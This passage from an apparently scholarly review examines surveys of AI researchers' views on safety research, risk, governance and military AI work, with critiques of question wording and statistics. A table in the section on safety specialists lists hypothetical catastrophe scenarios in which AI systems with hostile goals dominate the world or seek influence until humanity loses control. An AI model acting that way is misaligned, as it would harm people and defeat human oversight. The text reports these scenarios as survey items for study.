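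The team also did not ask what would cause the bad outcome. A respondent who feared that governments would use advanced AI to fight wars could have put 30 percent on "extremely bad" and still considered Russell's problem unimportant, because the machines fighting those wars would be doing what their owners wanted.

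## The 2019 survey and its broader definition of safety

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the 2019 survey with two colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and two from the University of Pennsylvania. They added many questions about governance, such as which companies and governments researchers trusted and whether they objected to military work. They again asked about the priority of safety research but published no question on Russell's argument. The Open Philanthropy Project again helped fund the survey, as did the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Department of Defense program that funds social science.

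Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people in September 2019, and 524 of them completed at least part of the survey, which took a median of 17.4 minutes. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the survey's immigration questions, reports that respondents worked or studied in 27 countries. The largest groups were in the United States (209) and the United Kingdom (54), and only 21 respondents were in China.

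The team registered its analysis in advance by filing a public plan, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the striking ones. Registration is useful for the regressions described below, but it matters less for a simple count of how many people ticked "more" and does not protect against a badly worded question.

The team did not release individual answers, because it had promised respondents privacy and some of them would have been easy to identify in such a small population. So outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the respondents who wanted more safety research also expected advanced AI soon.

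### Two counts of the people contacted

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, which covers the same survey's forecasts, Zhang and colleagues report contacting 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and a response rate of 20 percent. Most of the difference from 3,030 comes from the 352 people who had answered in 2016, whom that paper counts separately. The two groups add up to 3,004, which leaves 26 people unaccounted for in both papers. Overlap between the lists can't be the reason, because counting people on both lists only once would bring the total below 3,004.

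The response rates differ because one paper divides the 524 responses by 3,030, which gives 17 percent, and the other divides them by 2,652, which gives 20 percent. The forecasting paper also reports 84 responses from the people contacted again. If those 84 are among the 524, only 440 of the 2,652 authors from 2018 responded, which is also 17 percent. The governance paper describes the 524 as coming from everyone contacted, so 17 percent is the better figure.

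The forecasting paper also reports that, because of a technical error, some people received a survey with questions missing. The team sent out a corrected version, which respondents completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. The paper does not identify the missing questions, so some of the answers on safety may be from 2020.

### The new definition

Before the questions on safety, respondents read a new definition of AI safety research. It covered work that makes systems more robust, easier to trust and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". It gave three examples: making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems robust to "distributional shifts or adversarial inputs" (data unlike the training data, and inputs designed to fool the system), and making sure that a system's behaviour matches what its operator intends.

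| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What defines safety research | Its main aim is to minimise potential risks | It makes systems more robust, trustworthy and faithful to the operator's intentions |
| Work aimed mainly at better capabilities | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Interpretability | An example, if done for safety and robustness | An example |
| Unfamiliar or adversarial inputs | Not mentioned | An example |
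| Matching the operator's intentions | Not mentioned | An example |
| Long-term existential risk | An example | Not mentioned |
| Formal verification | An example | Not mentioned |
| Policy research | An example | Not mentioned |
| Who would give it priority | "Society" | The tech industry, academia and governments, "for instance" |
| "I don't know" as an answer | No | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues call their definition broad, and in one respect it is much broader than the 2016 definition, because a project's purpose no longer matters. If two teams study why an image classifier fails in fog, and only one is trying to prevent crashes, only that team's work meets the 2016 definition. Both teams' work meets the new one because it makes the classifier more robust. On this reading, a large part of ordinary machine learning could qualify as safety research.

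The new definition is narrower in other ways, and it does not use the word "risk". Policy research no longer fits, because it doesn't change how a system behaves. The definition also largely excludes misuse, since a surveillance system that does exactly what a repressive government wants is behaving as its operator intends.

The team removed the phrase "existential risk" from the 2019 definition, but technical work on Russell's problem, that a capable system may pursue a badly specified goal, still fits the example about the operator's true intentions. A researcher who wanted more of that work could answer "more" in either year. Someone who thought talk of human extinction was silly had one less reason to answer "less" in 2019. Formal verification could also still count as a way to make systems more trustworthy.

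Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they updated the definition after consulting machine-learning researchers who worked on AI safety. They reprint the 2016 wording but don't say what was wrong with it. The consultation is a good reason to think that the new definition resembled what safety researchers were doing by 2019. It is weaker evidence that the definition was neutral, because people in a field have an interest in describing it in a way that appeals to their colleagues. In an extended abstract published in 2022, Zhang and colleagues repeat the reason for the change but omit the old wording, so someone who reads only that version can't see how much changed.

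For the forecasts, the team gave the people it contacted again the old definition of high-level machine intelligence and gave everyone else a new one. It could have kept a direct comparison with 2016 on safety research in the same way, but the published questionnaire has only one definition of the term.

The 2019 survey also changed the priority question, replacing "society" with "the tech industry, the academic field, and governments" as examples of who might give safety research priority. Nearly all the respondents worked in industry or academia, so the question was more clearly about their own workplaces. It still allowed only one answer for all three, so a respondent who wanted a large government programme but no change at universities would presumably have answered "more". As in 2016, the question did not mention what would get less priority in exchange.

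### The answers on priority

The published table gives the number of people who chose each answer, which the 2016 paper did not.

| Answer | Number | Share of all 284 | Share without "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| Less | 11 | 4% | 4% |
| About the same | 68 | 24% | 25% |
| More | 109 | 38% | 39% |
| Much more | 84 | 30% | 30% |
| I don't know | 8 | 3% | |

In total, 193 of the 284 people wanted safety research to have more priority, which is 68 percent. Without the eight who didn't know, it is 193 out of 276, or 70 percent. The margin of error for the published figure at the 95 percent level is

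1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 284) ≈ 0.054,

or about 5 percentage points either way. If the respondents were typical of the researchers on the team's list, between 63 and 73 percent of those researchers wanted more safety research as the team defined it. Even the bottom of that range is a clear majority, and the median answer was "more". Only 15 people wanted less, about one for every 13 who wanted more.

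The 284 people who answered this question make up 54 percent of the 524 respondents and 9 percent of everyone the team contacted. The table lists no missing responses to the question, so the other 240 respondents apparently never saw it. Some had probably quit the survey before reaching it, and the technical error may have removed it for others. The team may also have shown it to only some respondents, although the questionnaire notes random selection for several other questions and not for this one. Random selection would only widen the margin of error, but if many people quit early, the 284 could be unusually patient or unusually interested in the subject.

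The 68 percent does not measure how many researchers feared a catastrophe, because a researcher could give extinction almost no chance and still want more work on problems such as image classifiers that fail in fog. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2016 question about the long-run effect of machines that match or exceed people at nearly all work. They report that the median respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 2 percent, down from 5 percent in 2016.

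In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues compare the 68 percent with 49 percent for 2016, the slightly higher of the two main versions of the earlier result. They describe the difference as "significant growth" in the priority researchers gave to safety, but add that the change in definition may have caused it.

### Familiarity, and who wanted more

Between the definition and the priority question, respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety research on a slider from 0 to 4. A 0 meant they were hearing of the concept for the first time, and a 4 meant, for example, that they had worked on it.

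| Familiarity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not familiar at all) | 8 | 3% |
| 1 | 71 | 25% |
| 2 | 90 | 32% |
| 3 | 72 | 25% |
| 4 (very familiar) | 42 | 15% |

One more person left the question blank. The average was 2.2, slightly above the middle of the scale. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from the United States averaged 2.5 and those with one from China averaged 2.0, but these groups had only 56 and 42 members.

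Respondents rated their own knowledge just after reading a definition of safety that included interpretability and adversarial inputs, both popular topics at NeurIPS and ICML by 2018. The 15 percent at the top may therefore include many people who had worked on robustness without thinking of themselves as safety researchers. The figure does not mean that 15 percent of the field was working on the long-term problems that Bostrom's institute and MIRI studied.

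The large majority in favour of more safety research did not depend on the people who worked on safety. Even if all 42 of the "very familiar" respondents wanted more, 151 of the remaining 242 respondents, or 62 percent, did too.

The team also used regression to estimate how much the priority answers tended to change with familiarity. They scored the priority answers from −2 for "much less" to 2 for "much more". Each extra point of familiarity was associated with an increase of 0.10 in this score, with a standard error of 0.05. On these figures, a person who had never heard of safety research would score 0.7 on average and a person who had worked on it would score 1.1, both closer to "more" than to "about the same".

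That relationship is weak. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that familiarity accounts for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in the priority answers. On its own, the result would just pass the usual test of statistical significance. But when many relationships are tested, a few are likely to pass by chance, so the team applied a stricter standard, the Holm method, which the result did not meet. The relationship shrank slightly, to 0.09, when the team adjusted for gender, workplace, and where people worked and had studied.

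Even a strong relationship would not have shown that learning about safety research makes people support it, because people who already think it is important are more likely to read about it or work on it. To tell these explanations apart, a team would have to ask the same people before and after they learned about it, or give information about it to a random half of the sample.

Gender was the only characteristic with a statistically significant link to the priority answers. After adjustment for the other characteristics, men scored 0.48 points lower than women and people of other genders, about half a step on the scale. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. About 91 percent of all survey respondents were men, which suggests that the comparison group had only around 25 people. The regression can't show the reason for the gap, but it may have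 little to do with safety research in particular, because men also gave lower ratings to the survey's list of AI governance issues in general.

The team found no significant difference between industry and academia, or between people who had studied or worked in different parts of the world. This is fairly weak evidence that these groups agreed, because the estimates were imprecise. The standard errors for type of workplace were about 0.15, so a gap of a quarter of a step could have gone undetected, and the estimates for the region where people worked were even less precise.

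### Support for pre-publication review

The survey also included a more concrete proposal. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2, a text-generating system, because it feared people would use the full version for "malicious purposes". It released the full model eight months later. Withholding the model was controversial in a field where researchers normally share their work freely.

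Zhang and colleagues asked whether machine-learning research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of harmful effects. They defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication before publishing. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what the institution did, for instance by leading it to withhold part of the research. They told respondents to take into account the resources this would require, including researchers' time.

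| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39% |
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20% |
| I don't know | 24 | 6% |

The paper reports 59 percent support, the sum of the two rounded shares. The counts are 223 out of 373, or just under 60 percent, with a margin of error of 5 points.

About a third of respondents opposed the review, while only 5 percent wanted safety research to have less priority. The reminder of the burden may be part of the reason, since a review would mean an hour-long meeting that could block the respondent's paper, while "more" safety research might not burden anyone in particular. But the review question also had no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to pick a side or answer "I don't know". The two questions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of mentioning a burden.

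The survey found support for review alongside a strong belief in openness. Among respondents asked about high-level descriptions of methods, 84 percent thought researchers must always share them. Among those asked about trained models, such as the one OpenAI had withheld, only 22 percent thought researchers must always share them.

People who wanted more safety research were also more likely to support review. Among the 257 people in this analysis, each step up the priority scale was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for review, which the team also scored from −2 to 2. Familiarity with safety research had a weaker association, of about 0.15. Both associations were statistically significant and changed little when the team included both predictors in the same regression. They were modest, with the priority answers accounting for only about 3 percent of the variation in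 support for review.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that researchers are interested in addressing the misuse of their work. That is plausible, and it would mean that some respondents connected safety with misuse even though the definition they had read was about systems obeying their operators. The link could also arise partly because some people tend to approve of whatever sounds responsible, and would favour both safety research and ethical review without having thought much about either.

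## Which problems researchers rated as important in 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked one question about safety research as a whole, and 68 percent of respondents wanted more of it. Earlier in the same questionnaire, respondents rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to "carefully manage" specific issues in the next ten years. Each person rated five issues, picked at random from a list of 13, on a slider from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important") in steps of a tenth, or answered "I don't know".

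The team reports ratings from 430 people, with 147 to 179 people rating each issue. The last column of the table gives the mean ratings of US adults from a 2018 survey with similar questions, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Issue | Researchers' mean | Standard error | US public's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
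| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 0.05 | 2.56 |
| Critical AI system failure | 2.57 | 0.05 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 0.05 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 0.05 | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 0.06 | 2.58 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 0.05 | 2.52 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 0.05 | 2.59 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 0.06 | 2.55 |
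| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 | 0.06 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 0.06 | 2.54 |
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 0.07 | 2.52 |

### Which differences are real

The standard error is roughly how far a mean would typically move if the team repeated the survey with new respondents. For two issues with standard errors of 0.05, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07. A gap has to exceed about twice that, or 0.14, to be unlikely to arise by chance. The top eight issues all lie within 0.14 of one another, so they are effectively tied. Criminal justice bias came first in this sample, but data privacy or surveillance could easily have come first in another.

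Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each issue's score differed from that of a single reference issue, correcting for multiple comparisons. The table's caption lists critical system failure as the reference, but the table has a row for that issue and none for autonomous vehicles, so autonomous vehicles must be the reference. Four issues scored significantly lower: US-China competition (by 0.80), hiring bias (0.40), unemployment (0.31) and value alignment (0.22). Cyber attacks scored 0.18 lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

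Value alignment came tenth, but its mean was too close to those of unemployment, cyber attacks, medical diagnosis, autonomous weapons and harmful content to rank it reliably among them. Its mean was clearly below that of autonomous vehicles.

Twelve of the 13 means fall between 2.18 and 2.59. Respondents rated each issue separately, so they could rate every issue as important. Most of the items were also aims that few people would oppose, such as "Protect data privacy". Because the scale stops at 3, a person who considered two issues very important could not show that one mattered more. The team also replaced "I don't know" and missing answers with an overall average, which may have brought the means slightly closer together.

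When ratings are bunched this closely, a small gap between means can reflect a noticeable difference in opinion. Suppose that 65 percent of respondents gave autonomous vehicles a 3, 28 percent a 2 and 7 percent a 1, while 50 percent gave value alignment a 3, 36 percent a 2, 13 percent a 1 and 1 percent a 0. These invented figures match the published means of 2.58 and 2.35, and roughly match the spread of answers that the standard errors imply. A gap of about 0.2 could therefore mean that about two thirds of researchers considered one issue very important, while only half said the same of the other.

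### Critical system failure and value alignment

Critical system failure scored 0.22 higher than value alignment, with a margin of error of about 0.15, although both are safety issues. Mostly different people rated the two, since each respondent received five of the 13 issues and only about one in eight, or 55 people, would have received both. But respondents received their issues at random, so the gap probably comes from the issues themselves rather than from who rated them.

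The order is odd if one reads the items literally. The value alignment item was "Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". An AI system that blacks out a region for days is neither safe nor trustworthy, so this item covers critical failures, among other things. Respondents presumably read it more narrowly. The team did not ask for their reasons, so any explanation is conjecture.

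The simplest explanation is that the critical failure item was more concrete. It gave two examples, "a multi-day regional power outage or a trillion dollar market crash", so respondents could see what would go wrong and how badly. The value alignment item gave no example and didn't state a harm. Researchers might also have objected to the phrase "human values", because people disagree about values and the item didn't specify whose would count.

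The ten-year horizon may also have affected the ratings. In a paper on the same survey's forecasts, Zhang and colleagues report that respondents collectively gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2060, about 40 years away. Someone who associated value alignment with such machines, as a reader of Russell's argument might, could consider it crucial in the long run but not urgent before 2029, whereas power grids and automated trading already existed.

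One result weakly supports this second explanation. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level machine intelligence earlier than those with degrees from North America, and they rated value alignment higher, at 2.51 against 2.18. But only 55 and 36 people in the two groups rated value alignment, and the difference in forecasts is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The Asian group also rated medical diagnosis higher by about the same amount, which is very unlikely to be due to their forecasts about human-level machines. A better test would directly compare the ratings of people with early and late forecasts, but the team has not published one.

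The US public rated the two issues in the opposite order, with value alignment at 2.55 and critical failure at 2.47. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The public also read different descriptions from the researchers. Their description of value alignment added the example that AI systems might end up "physically harming people", and their description of critical failure was far more extreme, with accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity or more.

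Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people give improbable risks less weight when they rate importance, because otherwise they would have rated the death of a tenth of humanity as more important. Respondents had good reason to think about probability, because they had first estimated how likely each issue was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. GovAI (2019), the longer report on this survey, similarly suggests that Americans may still have worried about advanced AI in the longer run, even though they rated harm from AI in the next ten years as less likely and less severe than most other global risks.

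If researchers discounted improbable risks too, the milder examples in their version may have raised their rating of critical failure, because a regional blackout is much easier to imagine happening by 2029 than hundreds of millions of deaths. The two surveys can't confirm this because both the wording and the respondents changed. A team could test it by showing random halves of one sample the same issue with different examples. Without such a test, the gap of 0.22 is poor evidence that researchers cared more about near-term accidents than about the long-term problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals.

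### Comparison with the public

The public's mean ratings were even closer together than the researchers', with all 13 between 2.47 and 2.62. Researchers rated ten of the 13 issues lower than the public did. For five of those ten, the gap is clearly larger than chance would produce: US-China competition (0.75), hiring bias (0.36), unemployment (0.23), value alignment (0.20) and cyber attacks (0.19). Zhang and colleagues write that researchers placed slightly more importance than the public on critical failure, criminal justice bias and autonomous vehicles, but all three gaps are within the margin of error.

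Researchers rated value alignment lower than the public did, but this may not mean that they found the problem less worrying. The public read longer descriptions, most of which covered what "some worry" could happen, and these may have raised their ratings. Technical training may also account for part of the gap, since Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans with degrees in computer science or engineering rated the issues as less important than other Americans did. The public sample was also entirely American, while the researchers worked in many countries.

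Differences in wording make the public's and researchers' ratings of US-China competition especially hard to compare. The public read about an "arms race" that could end in a rapid escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons, whereas the researchers' item mentioned only "risks from US-China competition over AI". Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have rated the item low because they believed in the risks but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them. The researchers' answers about trust make this plausible. When asked how much they trusted each organisation to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the US government an average of 0.94 and the Chinese government 0.38.

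### Differences by place of undergraduate study

The team also split the ratings by where respondents had taken their first degree, which is only a rough guide to nationality. The groups are small. Each issue received ratings from 17 to 31 people with Chinese degrees, 30 to 47 with US degrees and 30 to 43 with European degrees.

| Issue | China | US | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
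| US-China competition | 2.26 | 1.90 | 1.59 |
| Value alignment | 2.53 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| Critical AI system failure | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.50 |

The most convincing difference is on surveillance, where the European and Chinese groups' ratings differ by 0.71, about four times the standard error of the difference. The European group also rated US-China competition much lower than the Chinese group did, but the difference between the Chinese and US groups on that issue is not statistically significant.

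Respondents with Chinese degrees rated value alignment almost as highly as critical failure. But this group gave only 23 and 22 ratings on the two issues, so the margin of error on the gap between them is about 0.4, and the true gap could be the same as everyone else's. With so many combinations of issue and group, a few sizeable differences would also turn up by chance. Across all 13 issues together, neither place of study nor workplace made a significant difference to the ratings. The mean for value alignment was nearly the same in universities (2.36) and industry (2.38).

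### Views on military work

Developing treaties to prevent the misuse of autonomous weapons ranked in the middle of the list, with a mean of 2.47. In another part of the survey, the team asked whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in their country working on three kinds of technology: lethal autonomous weapons, which can select a target and fire without further human action; surveillance tools for intelligence agencies; and algorithms that help the military store and transport supplies. Each person answered about two of the three.

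| Answer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Number asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |

These answers vary much more than the importance ratings, partly because the scale ran from opposition to support. Only two of the 306 respondents strongly supported work on autonomous weapons. But three times as many respondents supported logistics work as opposed it, so most were not against military research in general, and their views depended on what the technology would do.

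Opposition to autonomous weapons was strong in every group, though somewhat weaker among the 41 respondents with Chinese degrees. Those respondents leaned slightly towards supporting surveillance research, while the European group leaned against it. Both positions match how the groups rated surveillance as an issue.

A researcher could hold these views without wanting more safety research as the 2019 survey defined it, because a weapon that kills its operator's chosen target is behaving as intended. Many respondents may have objected to the operators. Respondents rated their trust in the military of the country where they worked at an average of 0.83 out of 3. Those doing research in the US rated the US military at 0.73. The US public rated it at 1.56 on a slightly different question, which asked about confidence in it to develop AI.

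The team then asked those who opposed an application what they would do if their own organisation decided to research it, and let them choose more than one action. The percentages below are shares of everyone asked about the application, including people who did not oppose it.

| Action | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
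| Raise concerns with a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |

Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing. The survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in one option, although a person can withdraw a threat. All the answers were hypothetical, and about 80 percent of the survey's respondents worked in academia, where many probably never expected to face the choice. The percentages probably overstate how many would leave and are more useful as a measure of how strongly people objected.

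Respondents also gave their views on Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project that Google employees had petitioned against. Fifty-nine percent supported the decision (38 percent strongly), and 9 percent opposed it. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but gave no argument for keeping the contract, which may have raised support somewhat. Respondents who were more opposed to research on autonomous weapons were also more likely to support the decision, even though the question described Maven only as computer vision in support of military operations.

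## What polls of other AI researchers found

Grace and colleagues acknowledged that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning but not AI as a whole. Between 2016 and 2021, several smaller polls reached other groups, from senior AI scientists to people who worked full time on AI safety. The pollsters asked about the danger itself, its likely causes or particular uses of AI. None of them repeated the priority question, so their results can't confirm or refute the 48 and 68 percent figures.

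### The poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. The AAAI gives the title to people who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years, so the fellows were much more senior than the typical conference author.

Etzioni asked them one question. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41 percent, which is about twice that of the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the results, from which the numbers of people follow:

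| Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the poll that September in an article whose subtitle included the claim that, among people who should know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". He reached this conclusion by adding the last two rows, which total 92.5 percent, and treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

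Allan Dafoe, who worked on the 2016 survey, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known advocates of safety research as unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close, and he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late arrival dates.

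Their objection is correct and applies to most of the answers. The 20 fellows who chose "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence, although they could have worried about weaker systems. The other 60 thought it would arrive, but the dates they chose don't show whether they expected it to be dangerous. Anywhere from zero to 75 percent of respondents could therefore have seen superintelligence as a threat.

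The third option was also very wide, grouping someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 with someone who expected it in 2500. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one fellow's comment, "Centuries most likely. But not never". A person with that view might reasonably see no hurry, but Etzioni's options grouped such people with those who thought superintelligence could happen within their children's lifetimes.

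Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was weaker. They noted that more than half of the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 people in that group had responded, so "more than half" could mean 15 of them, and an outcome can be bad on balance without threatening humanity. Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would have overstated the result too, because the fellows could not answer "possibly" or "I don't know".

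In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data and maintained that his article had supplied some, but he did not address the objection that he had asked only about timing. His disagreement with Russell was narrower than the headlines suggested, because he mainly denied that AI risk was urgent. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quotes him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years.

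### Which disasters safety specialists expected

By 2020, enough people worked on AI safety and governance to survey them separately. That August, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56 percent) answered. The three published an abbreviated version of the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

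One survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100 percent among five explanations and an "other" category.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control |
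| Easily measured goals | Systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans far more destructive |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The first three involve systems that pursue the wrong goal, as in Russell's argument, while in the last two the systems may do exactly what their owners want.

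None of the five scenarios stood out, with median probabilities all between 10 and 12.5 percent. The median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent, although hardly anyone had published a description of one. When each respondent's probabilities for the three scenarios about wrong goals were added up, the median total was 50 percent. This is more than the sum of the three separate medians because respondents often put most of their probability on one scenario, and which one varied between respondents.

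Individual answers differed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less. On "Superintelligence", the average distance from the mean answer was 13 percentage points. That distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario, so they were nearly halfway between full agreement and that split. They were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

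Some of this disagreement may have come from the questionnaire. Clarke and his colleagues conceded that the scenarios were not cleanly separate and described the results as only "signposts". Two respondents with identical beliefs about a war fought with AI weapons might have divided their probability differently between the war and misuse scenarios. The definition of a catastrophe also included those caused by humanity using too little AI, which few readers would expect "AI risk" to cover.

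Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now considered the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. They may have become less worried overall or shifted their worry to other scenarios. They were relying on memory, since nobody had recorded their earlier estimates.

These percentages all assume that a catastrophe has happened. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a 12 percent chance of being caused by war if it does, puts the chance of catastrophe through an AI-driven war at 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2 percent. The team also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent.

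The spread matters for priority because each scenario calls for different work. Research on specifying goals, for example, would do little to prevent a war. Even people who had made AI safety their career could agree that it deserved more effort but disagree about where that effort should go.

### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Forty-four of them, about 38 percent, responded.

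In both questions, he asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
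| Systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

The first question is the closest these polls came to asking whether the world did too little safety research. But Bensinger defined "enough" relative to an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on the problem for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. A respondent could expect great harm without such an effort but not believe that a realistic increase in research would prevent much of it.

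Answers to the first question ranged from about 2 to 98 percent. The comments suggest that this was partly because respondents interpreted the questions differently. One respondent answered 50 percent to the second question but would have given about 15 percent on a narrower reading. Another pointed out that a wonderful future could still be drastically worse than the best possible one, so "drastically less" need not mean a disaster. A reader who commented on the results asked people not to cite them as "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI".

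The respondents were less alarmed than Bensinger had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents from that group, 11 (58 percent) did so. With so few people, the shortfall could be partly due to chance, and he thought the field had probably also changed since 2017.

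### Why the specialists need separate treatment

Both groups of specialists gave catastrophe a higher probability than the conference authors did. The conference authors' median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016 and 2 percent in 2019. A combined sample of these groups would not represent any actual population.

People mostly go into AI safety because they already think the risk is serious, so a poll of safety organisations partly selects respondents by their answer. Polling cancer specialists would similarly be a poor way to find out how many doctors consider cancer the most important disease. Safety researchers may still be right, and their disagreements are informative because they have spent more time on the arguments than most machine-learning researchers. But polling them can't establish how common their level of concern is in the wider field.

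When a poll pools safety specialists with other AI researchers, its average depends on how many of each respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that specialists give catastrophe an average probability of 30 percent and other researchers give it 10 percent. The pooled average would be 20 percent with 100 answers from each group, but 15 percent with 100 specialists and 300 others, even though neither group's opinions have changed. If specialists make up 2 percent of the field, the correct average is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 10 = 10.4 percent, almost the same as the average without them.

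The questions were also too different to combine. The conference surveys assumed that high-level machine intelligence would arrive and then asked about its effects. Clarke and his colleagues did not assume it would arrive, which would tend to lower the answers, but they counted disasters from too little AI, which would tend to raise them. Bensinger's question about loss of value covered even futures that most people would be very happy to live in.

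Summaries tend to lose these distinctions. The median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 5 percent probability to an extremely catastrophic outcome, but *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that 5 percent of experts predicted such an outcome. The post does separate the speculative fields from the technical researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

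### Polls in Japan and China

In Japan, *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention* (Ema, Akiya and colleagues, 2016) compared the views of AI researchers, social scientists, policy makers, science-fiction writers and the public, in two rounds in December 2015 and February 2016. Respondents were asked how far people should rely on machines in situations such as driving, disaster prevention and military activities. The AI researchers and science-fiction writers were both keen on introducing such machines, but the writers were pessimistic about the risks, while the researchers were not very concerned about unpredictable ones. Respondents as a whole thought the best time to consider ethical and social effects was when a technology reached practical use, rather than during basic research. By that reasoning, work on the dangers of systems that are still far off would also look premature.

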